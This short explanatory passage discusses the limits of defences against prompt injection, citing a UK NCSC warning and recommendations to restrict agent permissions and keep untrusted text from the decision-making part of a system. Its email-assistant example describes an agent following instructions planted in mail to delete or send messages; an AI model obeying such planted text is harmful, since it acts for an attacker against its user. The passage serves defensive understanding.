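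A complete defence against prompt injection may be impossible. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that defenders may only be able to make attacks less likely or less damaging. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides the next action. An email assistant that must ask its user before deleting or sending anything may still follow planted instructions, but the attacker also needs the user to approve the action.
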